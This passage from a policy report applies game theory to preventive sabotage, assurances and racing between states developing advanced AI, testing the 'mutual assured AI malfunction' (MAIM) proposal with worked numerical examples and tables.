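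Pauly gives several reasons why even a sincere threatener may punish a state that complies. The threatener may have other demands tied to the same punishment. South Africa's apartheid government expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever it did about its nuclear weapons, so giving them up offered no relief. The threatener may also have allies or a legislature that can punish independently. And a confession may reveal so much that the threatener decides to punish after all. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." His expectation of sanctions either way explains his defiance more simply than his fear of Iran does, though both may have played a part.

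American and British negotiators dealt with the problem of confession by telling Muammar Qaddafi's government what they already knew about Libya's purchases on the nuclear black market. Qaddafi gave up his program in 2003, and eight years later American and British air power helped overthrow him. Iran still accepted limits on its own program in 2015, so one broken promise doesn't rule out every later bargain, though the United States later left that agreement.

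*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* presents a model in which threats are useful in most disputes, but assurances are necessary only where war would follow without them.

### Paying the builder to hold back

A builder that has a good chance of hiding its program may want more than a promise of safety. In the repeated game by Debs and Monteiro, the threatener can offer it steady concessions, such as trade or territory, for as long as there is no sign of a program. Let x be the value of these concessions per period, above what the builder could get by fighting. In the earlier example, C is 0.7, G is 3.6, k is 0.1, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and an attack keeps the builder from trying again for three periods. Suppose the detection probability, p, is 0.5.

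If the builder keeps the deal, it receives x in every period, which is worth x/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it pays k. With probability p the threatener finds out, attacks and never pays again. Otherwise the builder collects x once more and then gains G. It keeps the deal if

x/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − p)(x + G) − k,

which requires x to be at least 0.179.

The threatener can save x by withholding the payment, but the deal then collapses and the two states return to secret programs and attacks. That costs the threatener an average of 0.204 per period, starting one period later, so the most it will pay is 0.9 × 0.204, or 0.183. The deal just holds. Written out in full, the condition is

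[(1 − p)(1 − δ)G − (1 − δ)k] / [p + (1 − p)δ] ≤ δ(1 − δ)C / (1 − δ^(N+1)).

The value on the left is the smallest payment that keeps the builder honest, and the value on the right is the largest the threatener will make. With the deal, the builder's payoff per period rises from 0.2 to 0.38, while the threatener's rises only from about 0.60 to 0.62. If p were 0.3, the builder would need at least 0.26, and there would be no deal.

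Concessions make attacking more attractive to the threatener, because an attack keeps the builder weak for a while without them. A threatener that is better at sabotage will therefore concede less. If an attack kept the builder from trying again for ten periods instead of three, the threatener would concede at most 0.092, and the deal would require a detection probability of at least 0.72 instead of 0.49.

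Very weak sabotage prevents a deal too. Suppose an attack stops the builder for only one period, and the threatener expects it to try again after that. Attacking then isn't worthwhile, so a builder caught cheating loses one payment but still finishes its program. Even with perfect detection, the builder will want at least 0.35 per period to hold back. The threatener will pay no more than 0.324, because above that it would rather live with the finished program.

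Patience can make cooperation harder here, although it helps in many repeated games because patient players care more about the future benefits they would lose by cheating. A finished program lasts forever, so a patient builder values it more and demands a larger payment to stop, while the one-off cost of building matters less. The table uses the same example, with p at 0.5 and N at 3.

| Discount factor (δ) | Smallest payment the builder accepts | Largest payment the threatener makes | Does the deal hold? |
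|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.156 | 0.190 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.179 | 0.183 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.179 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.176 | No |

As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(N + 1)[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ C,

where the square brackets hold the rise in the builder's war payoff, 0.4 in this example. The left side is then 0.8 and C is 0.7, so two extremely patient states can't sustain the bargain. They would need better detection, a smaller shift in power or a more destructive war.

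The two sides may be able to negotiate a smaller shift in power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war if states can bargain over the sources of their power, for instance by creating demilitarised zones. But the model assumes complete information, whereas the payments here are needed because the builder might cheat without being detected.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

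The builder can also make a promise to its rivals. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to destroy them. Such a promise would let the builder finish its program without being attacked first.

In their game, the builder is either restrained or aggressive, and only the builder knows which. It first chooses a signal of size m. The threatener sees the signal and either attacks, which harms each side by c, or waits. If it waits, the builder gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If the builder uses it, the threatener loses L, while the builder gains V if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Suppose c is 2, V is 6 and L is 10. Without reassurance, the threatener attacks if it thinks the chance that the builder is aggressive is more than 20%, because 20% of 10 is 2, the harm it would suffer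 by attacking. Assume it thinks the chance is higher than that.

| Kind of signal | When the builder pays | Example | Size needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | At least 6 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No size works |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | No size works |
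| Reducible cost | At once, but it gets the money back by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party | At least 6 |

Sunk costs can't show that a builder is restrained, because an aggressive builder gains more from avoiding an early attack. A restrained builder would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid losing 2 in a war. An aggressive one would accept up to 8, because it also hopes to gain 6 later. The aggressive builder would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. The same is true of installment costs.

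Tying hands and reducible costs work by changing what the builder will want to do later. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 6, even an aggressive builder keeps its promise, so the threatener doesn't need to know which type it faces. The penalty could reveal the builder's type only in the special case where an aggressive builder fears leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it fears war now. A penalty of 8 or more would then stop an aggressive builder from making the promise, and the threatener would attack it.

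*Hedging for Better Bets* is more optimistic about learning a rising state's intentions. In its model, the declining state partly contains its rival without going to war. A hostile rival then gains less from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is better evidence of good intentions. Patell and Guest's threatener has no such middle option. But limited containment would have to keep working as the rival grew, and it might fail once the rival had a decisive advantage.

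### Why a promise may not last

Patell and Guest call the first difficulty they raise the power-shift problem. A penalty that is large enough today may be too small once the builder has the advantage. If V grows from 6 to 60, a penalty of 6 no longer restrains an aggressive builder. The penalty may also hurt the builder less. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a state that has outgrown all others has less reason to care whether they trust it. It might still prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but Patell and Guest doubt that this preference would be enough to restrain it.

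One proposal is a deposit that the builder could keep using. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Because the United States could still use the chips, it would not need a return date, after which it would be free to attack. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be. A state with overwhelming power might also take the chips back, though it would have to overpower its rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy them.

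The type-shift problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive or lose an election to an aggressive one. If the promise would not bind an aggressive government, the threatener refrains from attacking only when the chance of such a change is at most c/L, or 20% in the example. With a 5% chance each year, the total risk passes 20% in the fifth year. If L were 100 because the threatener feared for its survival, the limit would be 2%, which the risk would exceed in the first year. A penalty that still exceeded V would restrain the new government too, so changing intentions matter most once growing power has made the penalty too small to deter aggression.

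Domestic law could make it harder for a new government to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but the wording would matter. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack by automated weapons.

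### Taking the option away

If no penalty is large enough, the builder could try to make itself unable to use its advantage against others. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The builder might leave dangerous abilities out of its AI systems, or train the systems to refuse to use them even when ordered to, but developers do not yet know how to make systems refuse reliably. Either way, a rival would have to confirm both that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even then, the builder could use a harmless system to invent weapons that worked without AI, or to design a successor with no restrictions.

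Restrictions could instead apply to the weapons. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy had attacked, but its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that shut itself off on entering a rival's airspace would need to detect only its own location. Either restriction would reassure a rival only if it applied to most of the arsenal.

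Another possibility is a mechanism that automatically locks or destroys some of the builder's key assets, such as military data centres, if the builder strikes first. This mechanism would need very reliable evidence of who attacked, because a rival could try to trigger it with a false alarm. Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept anything like this today.

### How much trust a rival needs

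Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them." They argue that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest object in a footnote that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately building trust.

In the game, Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a bare statement, since an aggressive builder could make the same one. But the threatener doesn't have to trust the builder fully, because it may doubt that the builder will ever have a decisive advantage. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get one. With the earlier payoffs, where c is 2 and L is 10, the threatener attacks only if it thinks the United States is more than 80% likely to use the advantage against it.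 If the threatener expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

These doubts are likely to shrink as the program advances. If both chances rise to 90%, the threatener attacks once it thinks the United States is more than about 25% likely to use its advantage. If L is 100, that threshold falls to about 2.5%, and it is hard to imagine any government being sure enough of a rival's restraint to stay below it. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim therefore fits the last stage of a race much better than the early ones.

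Some measures meant to reassure could also worry the threatener more. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret weapons developed with AI might lead a rival to think such weapons were on the way. Suppose the rules lowered the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it from 40% to 30%, but raised its estimate of the chance that the United States would get one from 50% to 70%. The rival would then put the overall risk at 21% instead of 20%, just enough to make attacking worthwhile in the example.

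Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on threats of sabotage and on verification instead, but their approach needs assurance too. A state that gives up its bid for superintelligence has to believe that its rivals will not sabotage it anyway or use the pause to finish their own.

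## When both sides can strike, and waiting becomes dangerous

In the games so far, one state builds and the other threatens. The leading AI powers do both, and each has a program that the other may fear and may be able to sabotage. A state that holds back has to worry about its rival's next strike as well as its rival's progress.

### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose two such states each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing the other's choice. A strike means sabotaging the rival's program and as much as possible of what the rival could use to hit back. The table gives the payoffs to either state.

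| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The state waits | 0 | −10 |
| The state strikes | −2 | −5 |

It is an equilibrium for both states to wait, because a state that struck a waiting rival would lose 2 through retaliation and lost trade. But they could also settle into an equilibrium where both strike, because a state that expects to be struck loses 10 if it waits and only 5 if it strikes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to do the same. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that nuclear deterrence has this structure, since each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

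A state's choice therefore depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to a strike by the other side. The expected payoff is −10q from waiting and −2(1 − q) − 5q, or −2 − 3q, from striking. Striking is better when q exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. A state that is 70% sure its rival will wait therefore strikes, although it would much prefer that neither side did.

One alarming report can push a calm government past that point. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that its rival is about to strike, and its warning system raises an alarm before 90% of real strikes and 5% of the time when no strike is coming. After an alarm, its estimate rises to 49%, so it strikes first, even though the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than real.

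### What makes waiting more dangerous

A state strikes when q exceeds the critical belief, a/(a + f). Here a is what the state loses by striking a rival that would have waited, instead of waiting too, and f is how much worse off it is if it receives the first blow than if the two sides exchange blows. In the base game, a is 2 and f is 5.

| Change to the base game | a | f | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
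| None | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| The first blow does more damage (−20 instead of −10) | 2 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Each side has an even chance of useful warning | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| Waiting costs 1.5 because a window is closing | 0.5 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Striking a waiting rival brings a gain of 1 | −1 | 5 | Always strikes |

A state with enough warning of an attack can respond, which cuts its own loss from 10 to 5 and raises the attacker's from 2 to 5. If the warning is too short, both effects disappear. Covert sabotage through a rival's computers might give no warning at all, whereas moving aircraft and ships usually gives some.

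In the last row, each state does better by striking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states strike and lose 5, though both could have had 0. If only one state has these payoffs and its rival knows it, both will still strike, because the rival will expect an attack and strike too, even if its own payoffs are those of the base game.

A state that can sabotage its rival today may lose that ability if the rival repairs the weakness in its network, moves its computers underground or finishes its program. Suppose that losing access would raise the rival's chance of success by 15 percentage points, and that the rival's success would mean a loss of 10 for the state. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 1.5 even if nobody strikes. At 20 percentage points the expected loss is 2, and any suspicion of the rival is enough to make striking worthwhile. *Against racing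 to AGI* suggests that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. Both sides would then be safer from sabotage, but until that happened each would have a reason to use its access before losing it.

Bas and Coe, who model the spread of weapons, illustrate a closing window with the Maori tribes of New Zealand, which began to get muskets from European ships in the early nineteenth century. Tribes that had just acquired muskets set out to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the motive was preventive, since the next ship might arm the victims. Nobody could predict where a ship would land or stop the nearest tribe from trading with it. The attackers were already ahead, like the AGI monopolist that Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely attacker.

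War can also come before either side has the new weapon. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and would have an 80% chance if it alone had the weapon. If both are equally likely to get it next year, neither expects its chance of winning to fall. If one has a 30% chance of getting it and the other 10%, the first can expect its chance of winning to rise to 56% and the second can expect its own to fall to 44%, which gives the second a reason to fight now. Both states also have a reason to fight now if they expect war as soon as one of them gets the weapon, because waiting would only postpone the destruction.

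### When neither side is sure of the other

So far, each state has known the other's payoffs. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the rival government would gain by striking alone and will certainly do so. An ordinary government would still wait, because it strikes only when the chance of being attacked is above 29%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the rival is unusually nervous, with a critical belief of 0.15. A nervous government strikes because the 20% chance of attack is above its 15% threshold. The total chance of a strike is now 30%, so an ordinary government strikes too. Ordinary governments therefore attack each other, although each had a 70% chance of facing another that wanted peace.

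Even small differences in how two states see the situation can have this effect. If neither knows which of them is more worried, a state that is undecided between striking and waiting should assume about an even chance that the other is more worried and will therefore strike. Peace then holds only if the critical belief is above one half, which means a must exceed f. The base game fails this test, but the game with warning passes if each side's chance of noticing an attack in time is above 37.5%.

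*Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) studies how this kind of doubt affects deterrence. It separates the predatory motive for attacking, the wish to take advantage of a peaceful rival, from the preemptive motive, the fear of waiting while the rival attacks. In its model, more weapons always help keep the peace when both sides know everything about each other's payoffs, but they can help or harm when neither side can be sure how the other sees the situation.

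Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 2 and f is 1 when there are few weapons, so the critical belief is 0.67. With more weapons, a rises to 3, but f rises to 5 because a surprise attack can now do great damage, and the critical belief falls to 0.38. With very large arsenals that survive a first blow, a is 12 and f is 8, and the critical belief rises back to 0.60. Peace is an equilibrium in all three cases, and an unprovoked attack becomes less attractive with each increase in weapons, but mutual suspicion is enough to destroy the peace only in the middle case.

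They also find that inequality can help, because a strong state has little to fear from a first strike and a weak one has little to gain from attacking. If a is 2 and f is 1 for the strong state, and a is 8 and f is 5 for the weak one, both critical beliefs are above 0.6. Two equal AI powers may therefore be more dangerous to each other than a leader and a distant follower, at least while the leader isn't tempted to attack for gain. The prospect of outsiders intervening to keep the peace can also improve behaviour. In the game here, outsiders who protected the victim of an attack would lower f.

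Defences can encourage or discourage a first strike. In an article prompted by the dispute over American missile defences, Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that a stronger state becomes more tempted to attack if it alone acquires a shield, because its victim can no longer retaliate effectively. In the table's terms, a shield might change the stronger state's payoff from striking unprovoked from a loss of 2 to a gain of 1. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI. If resilience cut the loss from a first blow from 10 to 6, the critical belief would rise from 0.29 to 0.67. But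 resilience would also soften any retaliation, so a rival could mistake it for preparation to attack. It is safest when both sides have it, or when it helps a state recover from sabotage without blocking retaliation for a larger attack.

### When sabotage becomes a policy

Root models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

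This is different from deterrence, where a state that stops building should escape attack. In a game where both states move once, at the same time, neither can base its sabotage on what the other has done. Root's result describes two states that cannot or do not wait to see what the other is doing, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, in which a builder that moved first and in plain view refrained.

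Root then adds breakthroughs that produce destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, in turn, and each makes the competition worse. Breakthrough weapons make losing more dangerous, and when preemptive strikes are possible, a state that waits may be struck first. The effect of repetition is more surprising, because repetition is the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. Chassang and Padro i Miquel point out that the usual argument for deterrence closely resembles the "grim trigger" strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again.

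An invented example shows how a technology race can defeat that remedy. Suppose each state gets 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A state that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 5, and the rival gets 0. Under a grim trigger, cooperation holds if each state values next year at 50% or more of this year. Suppose both value it at 90%, but each year there is also some chance that a breakthrough ends the game, whatever the two have done. A 20% chance lowers the effective value of next year to 72%, which is still enough for cooperation. If the chance is above about 44%, the game is likely to end too soon for the threat of lasting punishment to work. If sabotage also improved a state's chance of making the breakthrough itself, cooperation would fail at a lower yearly chance of a breakthrough.

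In Root's final extension, cumulative dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology could make cooperation possible again. Suppose, in the example, that sabotage by either side drives both to cut corners, which gives each an additional expected loss of 2.5. Sabotaging a peaceful rival is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual restraint is stable even in a single round. Mutual sabotage is also stable, at −1.5 each, because a state that held back alone would get −2.5. The shared danger has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt with a critical belief of one third, in which both states have a reason to cooperate but still have to trust each other.

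### Races in which nobody can stop the other

Models without sabotage help to show what the option changes. In one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two states choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B. At equal speed their chances are equal, but a state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

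(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a state gains on average by accelerating alone. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2. When c is 1, both states accelerate. When c is 3, it is stable for both to keep to the baseline, but also for both to accelerate, and a state accelerates if it thinks the chance that its rival will is more than one in three. If each side is slightly unsure how the other sees the danger, the earlier test applies, and restraint is safe only when c is more than 4, twice the gain from accelerating alone.

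Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this model, restraint is rational for a state only when c is large enough and the state expects restraint from the other.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. When c is 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as a slower pace earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore easier to keep up while AGI seems far away.

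*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which can be ahead of the other. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing is slower but completely safe, while a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how bad a catastrophe must be on the same scale before a state will pause.

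| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, but the loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning at equal pace | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two equal rivals think a catastrophe would be 1.5 times as bad as winning would be good, both race. If they think it would be twice as bad, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. At 10 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Roussel and colleagues think rivals are coming to see catastrophe as worse relative to winning, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the international network of AI safety institutes.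 Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and we can't infer from general concern about AI how a government would weigh catastrophe against losing to its main rival.

Between the leader and the laggard, a catastrophe cost of 2 produces a world of Subversion. The leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader can see this happening and has no good response, since racing too would only make it worse off.

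The threat of sabotage would give the laggard a reason to pause. Its expected payoff is 0.21 if it races and 0.12 if it pauses. If racing brought a 43% chance that the leader would permanently end the laggard's program, the laggard would do better to pause. The threat would also be believable if the leader expected to gain more from an attack than it lost by carrying it out. Stopping the laggard for certain would raise the leader's payoff from 0.51 to 1, so the leader would accept a loss of up to 0.49 from carrying out the attack. With a 43% chance of success, it would accept a loss of up to about 0.21.

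But the laggard may have the same option. Ending the paused leader's program would raise the laggard's payoff from 0.12 to 1 and let it finish safely at its own pace. It will attack unless it expects to lose more than 0.88 by doing so. In the model without sabotage, a rival may overtake a state that pauses, or cause a catastrophe that harms both. Once both can sabotage, a state that pauses also has to fear an attack, and each may want to strike first.

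*Against racing to AGI* describes the benefit of mutual sabotage threats as a reciprocal slowdown, whereas a race would make both sides speed up. That benefit depends on each side using sabotage only against a rival that goes ahead with its program. If either thinks the other will strike regardless, they are back in the game where each must choose whether to wait or strike.

### A disaster too large to matter

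Tan's model, in which the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy, concerns the end of the race. Either state can deploy its system, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first to deploy gains V. Otherwise everyone loses D. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other state: −(1 − π)D.

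The disaster term, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows. The printed proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion still follows from the formulas.

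Suppose I is 8, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each state will deploy once the prize is worth 10, although deployment breaks even only at 35. If the prize is worth 20, the first to deploy expects −12 and the other expects −20, so each hurries to deploy first. If D is 1,000 instead, the break-even point rises to 260, but each state still deploys once the prize is worth 10.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack survives. There the disaster counts only against attacking, so a larger one makes an attack less attractive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* concludes that people should give up the "comforting delusion that deterrence will save us." That conclusion is too broad, because Tan's argument is about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains a race, and the states in the model have no way to stop each other.

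The cancellation also requires each state to be certain that, if it waits, its rival will deploy. Suppose a state puts the probability of this at q. With the prize at 20 and D at 100, waiting is worth −20q and deploying −12, so the state deploys only if q is above 0.6. If D is 1,000, q has to be above 0.96, because a larger disaster requires the state to be more certain that its rival will deploy.

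Sabotage is one way to make a rival's deployment less certain. Suppose a state loses 2 by trying to stop the rival, and the rival deploys if the attempt fails. When D is 100, attempting sabotage is better than deploying first if it works more than half the time. When D is 1,000, a 5% chance of success is enough. Tan's result therefore doesn't hold if sabotage is even moderately reliable, and a greater shared danger becomes a stronger reason to stop the rival instead of racing it. But the losses from the attempt itself matter a great deal. If it also carried a 10% risk of a nuclear war in which the state would lose 1,000, sabotage would have to work more than 55% of the time.

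Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, which makes sabotage a poorer substitute for racing. If the state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's only 70%, a failed sabotage attempt leaves it worse off than deploying first would have. To be better than racing, sabotage then has to work two-thirds of the time when D is 100 and 37% of the time when D is 1,000.

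Tan proposes changing the prize instead. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would raise the point at which the states deploy from 10 to 60. At 60, deployment breaks even for the two states combined. But the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining an overwhelming advantage, which is the problem Patell and Guest found hard to solve.

Better information has mixed effects near the end of such a race. If a state can verify that its rival is years from deploying, Tan argues, it can put safety first, and successfully sabotaging the rival would give it the same kind of time. But a state that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The threat of sabotage can make the leading state rush too. Suppose its system is ready, the prize is worth 20 and D is 100, and losing the system to sabotage would leave it at its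 rival's mercy, a loss of 30. Deploying at once is worth −12, so it will deploy if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 40%. With D at 1,000, it would rather lose its system than deploy at once.

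## The mutual assured AI malfunction proposal, tested against the conditions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the MAIM proposal in March 2025. It was the deterrence part of a wider strategy, which also called for limiting the spread of advanced chips and keeping rivals from reaching superintelligence first. They argue that a government has a reason to disrupt a rival's project whether it expects the rival to keep control of superintelligence or to lose it. The disruption could range from covert interference to physical attack. If every leading power expects such disruption, none should try to gain a monopoly.

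### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal combines a forecast that states will behave this way with a recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable. Delaney calls these descriptive and normative MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney criticized Hendrycks and his co-authors for blurring the two. A defender replying beneath their article conceded that the Hendrycks paper could have been clearer. As this defender reads the proposal, it forecasts deterrence because AI projects need huge concentrations of computing power, which rival states can watch and cripple, and it recommends preserving that vulnerability even when new technology would let a state hide or protect its project.

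The original paper treated MAIM as already in force, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors wrote only that states "may soon enter" such a relationship and that they expected it to become the default.

Hendrycks and Khoja support the forecast with evidence that AI projects are vulnerable. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. This evidence shows that states could sabotage one another's projects. It doesn't show that fear of sabotage is holding anyone back, and there is little sign so far that it is. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading companies plan to hand AI research over to AI systems, which is the step Hendrycks and Khoja want states to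 deter. Those plans may still be too far from completion to provoke a threat, or the companies may not expect one.

### What each measure would change

Hendrycks and Khoja list several measures to make MAIM more stable, and Delaney suggests others for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. The table shows what each measure would change in the formal models.

| Measure | Intended effect | Possible drawback |
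|---|---|---|
| Agree on a ladder of escalating steps | Lowers C, because limited sabotage looks less like the start of a war | Gives the builder time to finish between steps |
| Tie sabotage to named activities | Shows the builder how much the threatener expects to lose | Lets the builder advance to just below the line |
| Put data centres in remote places | Lowers C, because an attack kills fewer people | Makes an unprovoked attack cheaper too |
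| Leave data centres unhardened | Keeps attacks likely to work and recovery slow (a high N) | Increases the advantage of striking first |
| Introduce transparency and verification | Raises p and reduces false alarms | May show an attacker where to strike |
| Stop short of the strictest cybersecurity | Raises p and makes covert sabotage easier | May let criminals or terrorists steal a model |

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the last measure would require security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the projects.

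Several measures make a justified attack more believable by reducing the attacker's losses from any attack, justified or not. Suppose two states each choose whether to wait or strike, and remote siting and an agreed escalation ladder cut the loss from striking a waiting rival from 2 to 1. A state would then strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 17%, instead of 29%. Reducing these losses therefore helps deter a builder but can make a crisis more dangerous. Transparency can compensate if it makes each side surer that the other is not about to strike.

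None of the measures raises k, the builder's cost, directly. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect a determined builder to spend heavily on protecting itself, which leaves less for research. In the base example, where G is 0.36 and k is 0.1, the builder refrains if the threatener detects 90% of programs and 90% of attacks work. If hardening cuts the success rate to 60%, the builder goes ahead unless the hardening costs more than 0.066, about two-thirds as much as the original program. Making protection expensive can therefore preserve deterrence, but only if its cost is large relative to the project's.

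### Stopping a program and avenging an attack

MAIM's name resembles that of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before a rival's program succeeds instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program, though by the definitions in this report it is mostly prevention.

Michael Mazarr of RAND objects, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ but deny that their argument depends on the nuclear comparison. Debs and Monteiro's game supports them on this point, because threats of preventive attack deter in it without any retaliation. But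 since the conditions are different, the long nuclear peace offers little evidence about whether MAIM would last.

Wildeford and Delaney compare AI sabotage in more detail with mutual assured destruction, which they say rests on seven factors. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive for a retaliation that would almost certainly get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI sabotage lacks some of these advantages and may lack the rest.

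Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. For example, they argue that a builder does not need to know who would sabotage its project, as long as it expects someone to. The detection condition supports this argument, since the builder's expected gain depends only on its chance of finishing. Attribution still matters if the threatener wants to add a penalty or show the builder which activity to stop. The rest of the comparison is harder to dismiss, because a threat to stop a program also needs a recognisable threshold, good visibility, reliable means of attack and a shared understanding of the danger.

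A more serious objection by Wildeford and Delaney is that the builder may be able to deter the sabotage. They point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals in support of the proposal. They argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. If they are right, the same vague threat could protect American data centres from sabotage.

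A threatener might avoid the problem by keeping its interference too small to provoke such a response, but interference that small may not stop a major project. The United States could also exploit the gap by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, an option Wildeford and Delaney describe as risky. The defender who replied to them called this "effective hardening" and agreed that it was plausible, though destabilising.

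Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would give one country lasting dominance, because China is only months behind and could steal the leading models. The defender answers that dominance depends on the gap in capabilities, which could be large even if the lag is short. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Stealing a model would reduce that gap, so the defender says theft is arguably a form of sabotage. But theft would not close the gap if the thief lacked the computing power to use the model.

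### A checklist for deterrence

David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven requirements in *Refining MAIM*, written in April 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. There must be a red line that the builder cannot avoid crossing and that the threatener can monitor and communicate clearly. The threatener must be able and willing to act. The harm it threatens must outweigh what the builder stands to gain, and the builder must decide by weighing harms against gains. The list leaves out two conditions from the formal models: stopping must make the builder safe, and neither side should gain by striking first.

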